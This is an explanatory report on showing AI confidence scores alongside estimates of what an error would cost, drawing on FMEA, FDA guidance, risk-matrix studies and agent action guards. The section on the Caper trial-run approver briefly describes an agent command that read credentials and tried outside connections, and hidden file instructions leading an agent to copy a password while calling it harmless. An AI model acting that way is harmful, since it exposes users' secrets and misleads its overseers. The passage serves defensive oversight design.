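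The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of ten or more, this raised the average scores of all ten models. But the models were so overconfident that every average was still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that 12 versions of small open models were similarly insensitive to the stated threshold. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have made them decline more questions, but the share they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that share from 20% to 91%. A model may therefore decline many questions because of the prompt's wording rather than the stakes.

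Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose, though at high thresholds they would still have scored better by declining everything. For now, it seems safer for the software around the model to apply the threshold, but that software still needs to be calibrated for the kind of work it handles. When Moon calibrated an external threshold on one set of questions and used it on another, the external threshold did worse at 75% than the one-line instruction.

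### When nobody knows the loss

Both formulas need a figure for the loss, and often nobody has a reliable one. A factory may never have had a housing fail, and the damage would depend on what was running at the time.

A rough estimate of the loss is often enough, however. Rearranging the checking rule shows that a check is worthwhile when the loss would exceed c / ((1 − p) × d). For a $200 check that always finds the flaw, that threshold is $2,500 at a score of 92%, $20,000 at 99% and $200,000 at 99.9%. An engineer who thinks a failure would cost between $50,000 and $500,000 should check at the first two scores, because her whole range is above those thresholds. She needs a better estimate at 99.9%, where the threshold falls within her range.

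*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) plotted the best threshold for every cost ratio from 1 to 50, because wrongly flagging a good edit seemed worse than missing a bad one, but it was unclear how much worse. A designer can use such a plot to see whether disagreement about costs affects any decisions.

A confidence cut-off implies a cost for errors even when nobody has stated one. An engineer who accepts every part that scores above 90%, when a check costs $200, is acting as if no failure could cost more than $2,000. The usual cut-off of 50% in a two-way choice treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

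Even with good data, someone has to decide whether to base the threshold on average or worst-case losses. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) examines AI that reads breast scans, where a missed cancer can lead to a large legal claim. On average, a miss cost about ten times as much as a false alarm, which would put the threshold at about 9%. In the worst scenarios, a miss cost 82 times as much in screening and 44 times as much in diagnostic exams, which would lower the thresholds to 1.2% and 2.2%. The average is reasonable for an organisation that can absorb an occasional large claim, but an organisation that could be bankrupted by a single claim has reason to use the lower thresholds.

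Injuries and deaths are harder to price, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, weights the comparison of costs and benefits towards safety. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. By the rules of thumb in other HSE guidance, the cost may have to exceed the benefit by a factor of up to three to count as grossly disproportionate when the risk is to workers, and by a factor of between two and ten when it is to the public.

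These factors would fit the checking rule, although HSE did not write them for AI outputs. With a factor of ten, the engineer would skip the check only if it cost more than ten times the average loss it avoids, and the housing's threshold would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. The factor is a judgement, and HSE offers no formula for it, but it has the advantage that other people can see and dispute it.

### Whose loss counts

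People affected by the same error may weigh it very differently. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, illustrate this with a clinic that uses AI to help read cancer scans. In their invented figures, the AI more than doubles the average value of the outcomes, from 0.18 to 0.40 per case. The clinic still ends up worse off, at 0.15, because of the 1% of cases in which the doctor misses a cancer with the AI that they would have found without it. Reviewers discover most of these errors and blame the doctor for deferring to the AI, but almost nobody reviews the cases in which the AI found a cancer that the doctor would have missed.

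The threshold for checking depends on which losses are counted. Suppose a doctor suspects cancer but the AI reports a clear scan. If she counts only the outcomes, she should follow the AI when the chance of cancer is below about 14%. If she also counts the blame for a miss, she should follow it only below about 5%. A consequence indicator based on the clinic's losses, including blame, would therefore lead doctors to send more healthy patients for further tests than one based on outcomes alone.

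No formula can determine whose losses should count, but a company can work out the threshold for each group and see whether the thresholds lead to different actions. If the chance of cancer is 30%, the doctor would order more tests under either threshold. Where the actions differ, someone has to choose between them. Wang, Wang and colleagues recommend documenting and auditing any losses that people set by hand. A wrong figure would otherwise move the threshold without anyone noticing.

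### Very large losses

If a failed housing could cause $1 billion in damage, the $200 check would be worthwhile unless the chance of a flaw was below one in five million. No factory could show that its tool was that reliable, so the engineer would have to check every housing, whatever its score.

Checking every part is the right policy for a few kinds of part, and a fixed rule is simpler than a calculation. NASA, for example, requires inspection of the whole surface and volume of every Class A part. But if a company treats too many errors as catastrophic, the threshold no longer helps anyone choose between cases. In the Wikipedia study, once a wrong flag was counted as more than 30 times as bad as a miss, the best threshold on the data was 100%, and the model could no longer separate edits worth flagging from the rest. When there are more parts than time to check them, the engineer can start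 with those where a check would avoid the largest average loss per hour of work.

When an error would be very expensive, checking may not be the best action, because a check can miss the flaw. Suppose a housing has a score of 92%, a $200 inspection finds 95% of flaws, and a machined replacement that is certain to be sound costs $1,000. The engineer should accept the housing if a failure would cost less than about $3,600, and inspect it if a failure would cost between that and $181,000. Above $181,000, she should replace the housing without inspecting it, because the expected cost of missed flaws is too high.

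Medicine has used a similar three-way choice for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the higher one, and orders the test only in between.

Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, increasing the loss from an error can by itself move an AI agent from acting on a stored fact, to checking it, to declining to act. In a simulation without human users, they varied only the size of the loss. Their program checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It never took a harmful action in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss did so 64.2% of the time.

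The program also has a fixed limit on the probability of serious harm, above which the agent may not act, however large the loss from declining. With this limit, nobody has to assign an exact loss to a catastrophe, but someone still has to decide what counts as serious harm and what probability of it is acceptable.

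## How a consequence estimate is produced

The $200,000 for a fallen motor and the $100,000 for a failed pump housing were assumptions. A real interface needs a source for such a figure, or at least for a grade such as "severe". A company can ask experts, grade the decision that the AI supports, trace or simulate what depends on the output, ask a language model, or try the action and observe the result. The work in this section covers how to produce and check the estimate, but none of it tested how professionals decide when they see the estimate beside a confidence score.

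### Expert scoring

A team carrying out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) scores each way a part or step can fail, called a failure mode. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, note that the aerospace and car industries have used FMEA widely and that healthcare adopted it in the early 1990s. The team works from a map of the process and its members' experience. It scores every failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often the failure happens) and for detection (how likely existing checks are to miss it, with 10 the most likely). Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN). For an AI tool, a failure mode would be a kind of wrong output, such as approving a flawed bracket.

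The trade magazine Quality Digest gives an example of two failure modes with the same RPN, although one can kill a customer and the other causes only minor annoyance. The table applies those scores to the bracket and the cover. As before, each has an 8% chance of a flaw. A load test catches 95% of the weak brackets, but nobody tests the covers.

| | Flawed bracket passed | Flawed cover passed |
|---|---|---|
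| Severity score | 10 | 3 |
| Occurrence score | 8 | 8 |
| Detection score | 3 | 10 |
| RPN | 240 | 240 |
| Share of flaws that later checks miss | 5% | 100% |
| Loss if a flawed part gets through | $200,000 | $50 |
| Expected loss | $800 | $4 |

The RPNs are equal even though the bracket's expected loss is 200 times the cover's, because the scores are ordinal. They rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are. Multiplying the scores treats a severity of 10 as 3.3 times as bad as a severity of 3, when the loss is 4,000 times as large. It also treats flawed covers as 3.3 times as likely to get through as flawed brackets, when they are 20 times as likely. The product also depends on arbitrary labels. If the team called its top severity level 20 instead of 10, the order of severities would stay the same, but the bracket's RPN would double.

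The Automotive Industry Action Group's FMEA manual (AIAG, 2008) already suggested not using the RPN as the main measure of risk. According to Quality Digest, the earlier approach also required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. AIAG's newer handbook, written with the German car industry association VDA, replaces the RPN with tables that assign an "action priority" (AIAG, *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*; VDA QMC, 2023). The tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

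A consequence indicator should use only the severity score from an FMEA, because an RPN or an action priority already includes how often the failure happens. The confidence score covers the likelihood of error for the particular output, so showing it beside either one would count likelihood twice. The severity entry can also include more than one consequence. According to VDA QMC, the newer method for manufacturing processes covers effects on the company's own plant, the plant that receives the part and the end user, where these are known. An engineer on the factory floor may know only about the effects on their own plant.

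An FMEA can leave out a failure that the team didn't think of, and its scores may mean little outside the team. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* collected high-risk failure modes from many clinics' analyses, 475 of them with an RPN. The scales and their definitions differed between studies. Some teams chose scores by consensus, while others surveyed their members and averaged or otherwise analysed the responses. The review warns against using the collected scores for any analysis. A hospital that buys an AI tool therefore can't simply copy another hospital's severity scores into it.

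### Grading the decision that the AI supports

A company can start from the decision, rather than from a list of failures, and work out what would happen if it were wrong. *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard known as V&V 40, does this for computer models of medical devices. Under the standard, a model needs more evidence the more heavily people rely on it and the more serious the consequences of a wrong decision. The 2018 edition is the most recent.

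The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted the idea for AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first writes down the question it wants to answer, what the AI will contribute and what other evidence it will use. It then separately grades model influence, which is how much the AI's evidence counts relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how significant the harm from a wrong answer could be. Together, the two grades give a "model risk" that runs from low to high.

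The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI vision system checks whether each vial holds the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means, so the influence is low and the model risk is medium.

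Sampling Drug B's vials lowers the model's influence but does not change the consequence of an error. FDA explicitly tells companies to grade the consequence without regard to how they use the model. Separating the two would also help on a screen. The warning "Motor may fall" is true of a bad bracket whether or not a load test follows, and the engineer can see the load test separately.

FDA also recommends considering the probability of harm when grading the consequence. Based on the definition, this means the probability that a wrong decision leads to harm, not the probability that the AI is wrong. A designer who confused the two probabilities would count the AI's likelihood of error twice, as with the RPN.

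For an interface, the main weakness of this method is that it grades a whole use of the AI rather than each output. In the Drug A case, wrongly calling a participant low-risk could be fatal, while wrongly calling one high-risk would mean a night in a hospital bed. A single grade of "high" would put the same warning on both outputs. The method also relies on judgement, and FDA expects companies to discuss their grades with the agency. The method is meant for deciding how thoroughly to test a model before use, and it does not require anyone to show the grade to the person who acts on the output.

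The drug guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington. That month the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. According to Covington, the paper grades a function by what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. It doesn't specify how much testing each combination would need.

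*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, a consultancy, 2026) reports some of the FDA paper's examples. Advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Functions for patients may also get a higher consequence grade than functions for clinicians, because patients can't check the output. The consequence grade here therefore includes the chance of catching an error, whereas in the drug guidance the check on Drug B's vials counted under influence. Two companies may therefore mean different things by "consequence".

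### Tracing and simulating the effects of a wrong value

When an AI produces a number that other work depends on, software can list all the work that an error in the number would affect. It reads a record of which calculations, drawings and orders use which values, and follows the links forward from the AI's number.

Suppose an AI tool reads a motor's weight from a scanned datasheet as 45 kg when the true weight is 54 kg. Tracing where the figure is used might show that it affects the thickness of the bracket, the size of its bolts, the lifting plan and the shipping label. This shows how far the error spreads but not how serious it is, since a wrong shipping label and an undersized bolt each count as one item.

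A simulation can show which parts could be overloaded if the 45 kg weight is wrong. The software replaces 45 kg with another plausible value, recalculates and compares the results. At 54 kg, the load is 20% higher. A bracket designed to hold 1.5 times the expected load can still hold 1.25 times the real one, but bolts designed to hold 1.1 times the expected load can hold only about 0.92 times the real one and may fail. The indicator could then read "If the true weight is 20% higher: bolts overloaded", which is more useful to an engineer than a list of four documents.

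Tracing misses any link that the record doesn't contain, such as a figure copied by hand into a spreadsheet. It can also find too many dependencies, because in a large design almost everything depends on almost everything else. For a simulation, someone has to choose which wrong values to try, and the choice affects the result, since a misread digit might add 20% to the weight while a misplaced decimal point would multiply it by ten.

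The simulation may be wrong, and the V&V 40 standard was written to address that problem. As a worked example, ASME (2026) applies the standard to a simulated fatigue test meant to find which size of tibial tray, a component of an artificial knee, is most likely to fail. In the United States, the rules for this kind of model are more developed than those for AI. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is final guidance for physics-based models, and MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the guidance excludes standalone machine-learning models. A device company could therefore have better-established grounds for trusting its estimate of what an AI error would do than for trusting the AI.

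### Asking a language model

AI agents can take so many different actions that nobody can score them all in advance. A designer can instead give a language model a description of the proposed action and ask whether it would be harmful or hard to undo. The answer may be a yes or no, a grade or a sentence of explanation. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way. The agent browses the web, runs code and handles files, and its "action guard" has a language model judge whether an action is harmful or irreversible before deciding whether to ask the user. For instance, an agent booking an employee's shuttle to work can search on its own but ask the employee to approve the booking.

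Fixed rules can handle the obvious cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions outright, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends everything else to a person. The gate classifies actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do. It blocks safe actions if it has too few categories, and the classifier becomes hard to maintain if it has too many. The paper proposes a design and doesn't measure how well such a gate works.

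Tests on other kinds of text give some idea of how well language models judge severity. In a pilot for *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two model judges and a human expert rated the severity of errors in 100 AI responses on the same nine-level scale. The judges caught every response that the expert rated severe, but they flagged about five times as many as the expert did. Going by the published rates, the expert placed only two responses at or above one of the severity cut-offs, while the judges flagged 11. Catching both is little evidence that a judge will catch the next severe error, and nine false alarms in 100 responses would be a nuisance in daily use.

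*MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores with the judgements of human annotators on 100 samples of counselling dialogue. The two agreed on whether a response was harmful in 78% to 87% of usable cases, which the paper calls strong alignment. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the raw agreement is therefore what two raters would reach by chance if both called most samples harmful. The test also reduced the five severity levels to harmful or not harmful, so it doesn't show whether the model can tell a serious harm from a mild one.

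Models may also rank errors differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people's scores for colour errors and age errors differed by 20 points on average. The scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, differed by 2 points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's scores for errors about the type of thing and errors about age differed by 13 points, while people's scores for the two were almost the same. Adding a constant to the model's scores would not fix this, because their order is wrong as well as their level.

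A model can rate severity consistently and still be wrong, because it may repeat the same mistake. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) had GPT-4o evaluate the same websites twice for usability problems. Its severity ratings varied more between the two runs than its decisions about whether a problem existed, though they still matched reasonably well. The paper recommends using the ratings to guide experts, not to replace them.

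Experts' judgments may not be a firm standard for comparison. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), radiologists independently graded the clinical severity of wrong AI answers as low, moderate or high. Their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.02). The paper presents this value as evidence that the errors varied in severity, although kappa normally measures agreement between raters. The paper also gives two different figures for raw agreement. The result is too unclear to establish how well radiologists agree, but it is a reason to have several experts grade the same errors before treating any one expert's grades as correct.

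### Observing a trial run

A language model that reads only the text of a command can judge only what the command appears to do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a coding agent's command to clear out old build files and recompile a program. In one project, the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, the same command deletes the source code and its history, because a file it relies on contains different instructions.

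The Caper system runs an AI agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. The agent works in an isolated container with no network access. Caper saves a snapshot of this workspace, runs the command there and records what it does. It then condenses the recording into a short report of the consequences, including changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords or other protected data. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command. Caper keeps the changes if the command is allowed. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

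In one recorded case, the agent ran a script whose name suggested it checked a project's software dependencies. The script read a credentials file and tried to connect to outside addresses. Caper reduced 165 kilobytes of recorded activity to a 3.4-kilobyte report, and the approving model blocked the command.

Wu and colleagues used a language model as the approver. They found that giving it the predicted effects of commands reduced harm but not the blocking of safe commands, while giving it the observed effects reduced both. A developer might read the report less carefully than the model did, or understand it better.

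A trial run shows what happened, but someone still has to decide whether it was bad. Deleting a folder could be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for, so Caper's approver also sees the user's request. The trial can miss later effects, such as a job that the command schedules for the next restart. It also can't include irreversible actions outside the container, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, because trying them would mean actually doing them. Caper can record an attempt to send data to an outside server, but it can't show what the server would have done with the data.

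Physical work has partial equivalents of a trial run, such as the load test on the bracket. The test reveals whether this bracket is weak, but not what the motor would hit if it fell. The factory still needs an expert or a simulation to estimate the consequences.

### Why the estimate needs its own source

Suppose the factory's tool identifies each part from its scan before comparing it with the design, and it mistakes a bracket for a cover. It then compares the bracket with the wrong design, so its "pass" is worthless. If the tool also produces the consequence indicator, the same mistake will make the engineer see "If wrong: cosmetic damage, $50", a cost estimate 4,000 times too low. If the indicator instead took the part number from the production order, it would show that a motor might fall, and the mismatch might expose the error.

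The estimate can't be completely independent of the AI, because it has to describe the AI's output. But facts about what the output affects can come from elsewhere, such as a parts database, an FMEA or a recording of a trial run. Caper's report comes from a record of the command's operations, not from the agent's account of its intentions. This matters most when something has misled the agent. If hidden instructions in a file persuade the agent to copy a password, the agent may also describe the copying as harmless. Wu and colleagues tell their approver to treat all its input as evidence and to ignore any instructions in that input.

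Using a second model only partly solves the problem, because both models may rely on the same faulty source or, if they were trained similarly, have the same blind spots. Innolitics reports that the FDA, in its discussion paper, expects whoever grades a medical AI's answers in testing to be independent of both the company selling it and the developer of the underlying model, even when the grader is a language model. A company could apply the same rule to the model that rates consequences.

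### How estimates go out of date

The consequence of an error can change while the AI and its confidence scores stay the same. If the factory drops its load test to save time, the bracket's expected loss rises from $800 to $16,000, but the indicator on the engineer's screen will not change unless someone updates it. An indicator also becomes outdated if a customer starts mounting the bracket above a walkway, or if a company deletes the backups that made a database error reversible.

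Each method can go out of date. An FMEA describes the process as it was when the team met. A dependency record becomes inaccurate when someone adds a link without recording it. A language model's ratings can shift when its supplier updates the model, and Covington notes that the FDA is asking device makers how they would detect and respond to such updates. A trial run is accurate when it happens, but a later edit to one file can make the same command dangerous the next time it runs. Caper avoids this by keeping the trial's result if the approver allows it, so the command doesn't have to run again.

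The person responsible for an estimate should review it whenever any of the facts behind it changes. For the bracket, these include the design, the load it carries, where it hangs and what tests follow. Putting a date on the estimate would also help, but a review on a fixed date can come too late.

### Auditing estimates against incidents

An organisation can check its consequence estimates against what happens when the AI is wrong. To do this, it has to store what the user did and what the user saw, including the output, the confidence score, the consequence indicator and the version of each. Without that record, an investigator could only guess whether an engineer had seen "motor may fall" or "cosmetic damage".

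*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot reporting system that can serve as a model. Staff reported incidents and near misses, safety officers investigated the causes, and an officer trained in FMEA checked whether each report of a new issue belonged in the clinic's risk assessment. If the assessment already contained the failure, the officer linked the report to it. Otherwise, the report could point to a gap in the assessment. Shebl and colleagues similarly tested the validity of two hospital teams' FMEAs for the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin by comparing them with the hospital trust's incident database. They also showed the results to other healthcare professionals, which can reveal a missing failure before it hurts anyone.

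For an AI tool, the reviewer would check whether the indicator showed the consequence that occurred and graded its severity correctly. The actual damage can be a misleading guide to whether the grade was correct. If a motor falls at night onto an empty floor, the loss may be $5,000, but the estimate of $200,000 was not necessarily too high. Reviewers should therefore also judge what could reasonably have happened, and count near misses.

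Incident reports mainly reveal consequence estimates that were too low. People rarely file a report when a harmless error is marked as severe, so a system that flags five times too many errors as severe could still look excellent in an incident review. To find overestimates, the organisation has to take a random sample of outputs with high consequence ratings and ask experts what would have happened if each output had been wrong.

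Low ratings also need to be checked on a sample of errors, because serious incidents are rare. As with the pump housings, a short clean record proves little, since the true rate of serious harm could still be around 3% even if 100 errors rated "minor" caused none. Expert review of those 100 errors would test the rating without waiting for an accident.

An organisation can also build test cases in pairs. For one of their benchmarks, Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, and paired each with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. A system that blocks both is reacting to the wording rather than the consequences. The factory could do the same with two identical scans of a bracket, one ordered for a display model and the other for a working machine. If the indicator shows the same warning for both,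 its warning doesn't reflect how the bracket will be used.

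## Ways to put confidence and consequence on one screen

Once the factory has a calibrated confidence score for the bracket and a sound estimate of the consequences if it fails, it can show them to the engineer in at least six ways. Each leaves a different part of the decision to her. In the table, the tool has passed the bracket with 92% confidence, a failure would cost $200,000, a $100 inspection finds any flaw, and no load test follows.

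| Form | What the engineer sees for the bracket | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels | "Confidence: 92%. Loss if wrong: $200,000" | Whether the two together justify an inspection |
| One combined rating | "Risk: medium" | Whether the problem is a doubtful result or a serious consequence |
| Score beside its threshold | "Confidence: 92%. Needed to skip inspection: 99.95%" | Why the threshold is so high |
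| Sentence | "Confidence: 92%. If wrong: motor may fall. No load test after this step." | How much a fall would cost |
| Interactive view | The likely results of "install now" and "inspect first" | Which choices to compare |
| Interrupting prompt | A box that she must answer before installing the bracket | What the software's silence about other parts means |

None of the studies below compared a confidence score alone, a consequence indicator alone, and the two together. Most tested only one of them, or tested both mixed with other information.

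### Two separate labels

Showing the score and the loss side by side lets the engineer see that the bracket and the cover have the same score but very different losses. She can also sort a list of parts by either. But she has to work out the expected loss herself, which she can do from "92%" and "$200,000" but not from "high confidence" and "high severity".

Some software developers already work with paired labels. Bandit, an open-source scanner for security flaws in Python code, gives each finding a severity and a confidence, each rated low, medium or high, and users can filter by either. For example, a database query built from pieces of text may get medium severity and low confidence, because it could be open to attack or harmless. Semgrep, a scanner for many programming languages, records confidence separately from impact in its security rules. In both tools, the people who write the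 rules generally set the levels, so "high confidence" is a judgement about a type of finding, not a measured probability for one line of code.

A scanner's severity label, however, shows how bad the flaw would be if the finding is right, not the consequence of a wrong finding. A developer who acts on a false finding may lose only ten minutes. The developer should therefore start with findings that have high severity and high confidence, while the engineer should start with parts that have a high loss and a low score. A company that copies the scanners' layout needs to make clear which kind of severity it is showing.

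In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested a display that combined information about confidence and consequences. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each alert came with an AI recommendation, and participants saw four alerts in each of four displays.

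| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability bars and severity colours | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Participants did significantly worse with the bars and colours than with either of the last two displays. Nobody saw the bars without the colours, the colours without the bars, or the recommendation alone, so this doesn't show that the pairing fails. The colours also showed how severe the alert was, not how severe an error about it would be. And the accuracy figure doesn't account for how serious each mistake was, so it would not reflect the main benefit of showing severity. But the result suggests that a bar and a colour give people little to check an answer against.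 Forty-two percent of participants said they glanced at this display but rarely inspected the details.

### One combined rating

A combined rating reduces confidence and consequence to one word or colour. Designers often take it from a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with a rating in each cell. The engineer has little to read and nothing to calculate, but she can't see why a part got its rating. "Medium" may mean a doubtful score on a cheap part, which a clearer scan could settle, or a good score on a part whose failure would be dangerous, which may need a load test.

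*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed the mathematics of these grids, without testing users. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, a matrix can be "worse than useless", ranking hazards less accurately than chance.

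Suppose the factory's matrix has dividing lines at a 10% chance of a flaw and a $50,000 loss. A part is rated "high" if it is above both lines, "medium" if it is above only one, and "low" if it is above neither. The table lists the bracket and the cover, along with three invented parts.

| Part | Confidence score | Loss if flawed | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drip tray | 86% | $5,000 | $700 | Medium |
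| Fan housing | 92% | $35,000 | $2,800 | Low |
| Hoist arm | 99% | $70,000 | $700 | Medium |
| Bracket | 92% | $200,000 | $16,000 | Medium |
| Cover | 92% | $50 | $4 | Low |

The fan housing has four times the expected loss of the drip tray or the hoist arm, but a lower rating than either. It has the same rating as the cover, although its expected loss is 700 times as large. If an inspection costs $100 and finds any flaw, the engineer should inspect everything here except the cover, so a "low" rating on the housing would mislead her. Factories may often face this pattern, because they tend to take the most care over the parts that could do the most damage.

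A finer grid would make such mistakes rarer but would not eliminate them. They can happen with official matrices too. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox's work in which the method in a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

A designer could show the whole grid, with the bracket marked in its cell, so that the engineer still sees both facts. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how well people read such grids in two randomized experiments with 2,699 people in Britain. The examples were flood risks and didn't involve AI, so the experiments tested showing likelihood and severity together but not reliance on a tool's output.

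Participants answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks had fallen more in likelihood. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix got 7.6 right on average and people who read a short text got 7.2, which was not a significant difference. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the severe and likely corner did do better than those who read the text, but they averaged only 7.75.

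The numbers on the axes made a much bigger difference. In the second experiment, each level stood for a value five times the one before it. Some participants saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary numbers and 10.4 with the steeper ones. The steeper numbers still helped after the researchers excluded questions that people could answer directly from the axis, but participants who saw them got only 58% of the questions right.

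For the factory, this is a reason to show losses in dollars instead of severity scores from an FMEA.

Colour can also distort decisions. In a leaflet, the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, reports that coloured cells biased people towards moving a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias. An engineer might therefore spend an hour moving a part from amber to green, when the same hour spent on a red part would reduce expected loss more but leave the part red. The centre recommends leaving out colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

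### The score beside its threshold

If the screen shows "Confidence: 92%. Needed to skip inspection: 99.95%", the software has done the expected-loss calculation and the engineer only has to compare two numbers. For the cover, it would show "No inspection needed at any score". Of the static displays, this one shows most clearly what to do, but it hides the loss and the inspection cost used to calculate the threshold. If someone enters the bracket's loss as $200 instead of $200,000, the threshold drops to 50% and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

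On a bar that runs from 0 to 100%, 92% and 99.95% also both look nearly full, although the bracket's chance of a flaw is 160 times the limit. Writing "8 in 100" and "1 in 2,000" may not help much because, according to Sutherland and colleagues, people more often mistake which of two risks is higher when the denominators differ. Writing "160 in 2,000" beside "1 in 2,000" would make the gap obvious.

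None of the studies in this section tested this form with users. The simulation of security alerts described earlier found that a cost-based cut-off greatly reduced losses, but in that simulation the software always applied the cut-off. An engineer who has seen dozens of sound parts at 92% may decide that the 99.95% threshold is excessive and install the bracket anyway, since the threshold alone doesn't show her why 92% is too low.

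### A sentence about what would fail

A written warning such as "If wrong: motor may fall. No load test after this step" gives the engineer a reason she can compare with what she knows. If the bracket is for a display model, or a colleague has just restored the load test, she can see that the warning doesn't apply. She couldn't see that from "$200,000" alone. But sentences take longer to read than numbers and are harder to rank. "Motor may fall" and "pump may leak" don't show which loss is larger or by how much.

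The experiments closest to this form are on agent transparency, meaning how much an AI system shows people about its plans, reasoning, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants send unmanned vehicles on missions. An AI agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants saw only the plans in one block of missions, the plans and the agent's reasoning in another, and the plans, reasoning and uncertainty in a third.

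*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that showing the reasoning raised acceptance of right recommendations by 11 percentage points, to 87%, and rejection of wrong ones by 12 points, to 67%. Adding the uncertainty raised acceptance of right recommendations only to 89%, but rejection of wrong ones to 81%. Participants were therefore better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, not just more cautious, and they took no longer to decide.

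This result supports telling people about a specific uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". It is weaker evidence for telling them about consequences. The theory behind the experiment groups predicted outcomes with uncertainty, but according to Bhaskara, the most detailed display added only the uncertainty.

Other experiments in the same review did show predicted outcomes, with mixed results. In one by Wright and colleagues (2015), people guiding a team of soldiers and a robot used more fuel when a graph predicted how each route would affect their total resources than when they saw only the reasoning. Another, by Selkowitz and colleagues (2016), is a rare case of showing severity and uncertainty in a single graphic. One to three red blocks showed how severely a robot's actions would drain its resources, and half-transparent blocks showed uncertainty.

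Participants in the experiment understood the robot's reasoning and likely results best when they saw the blocks without the uncertainty, but the scores with and without it did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding uncertainty did any harm, though Bhaskara takes the result as support for the idea that too much information can be a bad thing. The experiment also didn't measure whether people accepted the robot's mistakes.

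*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) comes closer to testing confidence and consequences together. Its 131 student participants each chose vehicles for 200 missions, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, a detailed display showed how the AI had reached its advice and how factors such as rain were projected to affect both candidate vehicles. About half the students also saw whether the AI was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

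The detailed display made students more accurate and faster. The confidence label had no overall effect, and adding it to the detailed display brought no extra benefit. Students did pay attention to the label. When the AI was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right.

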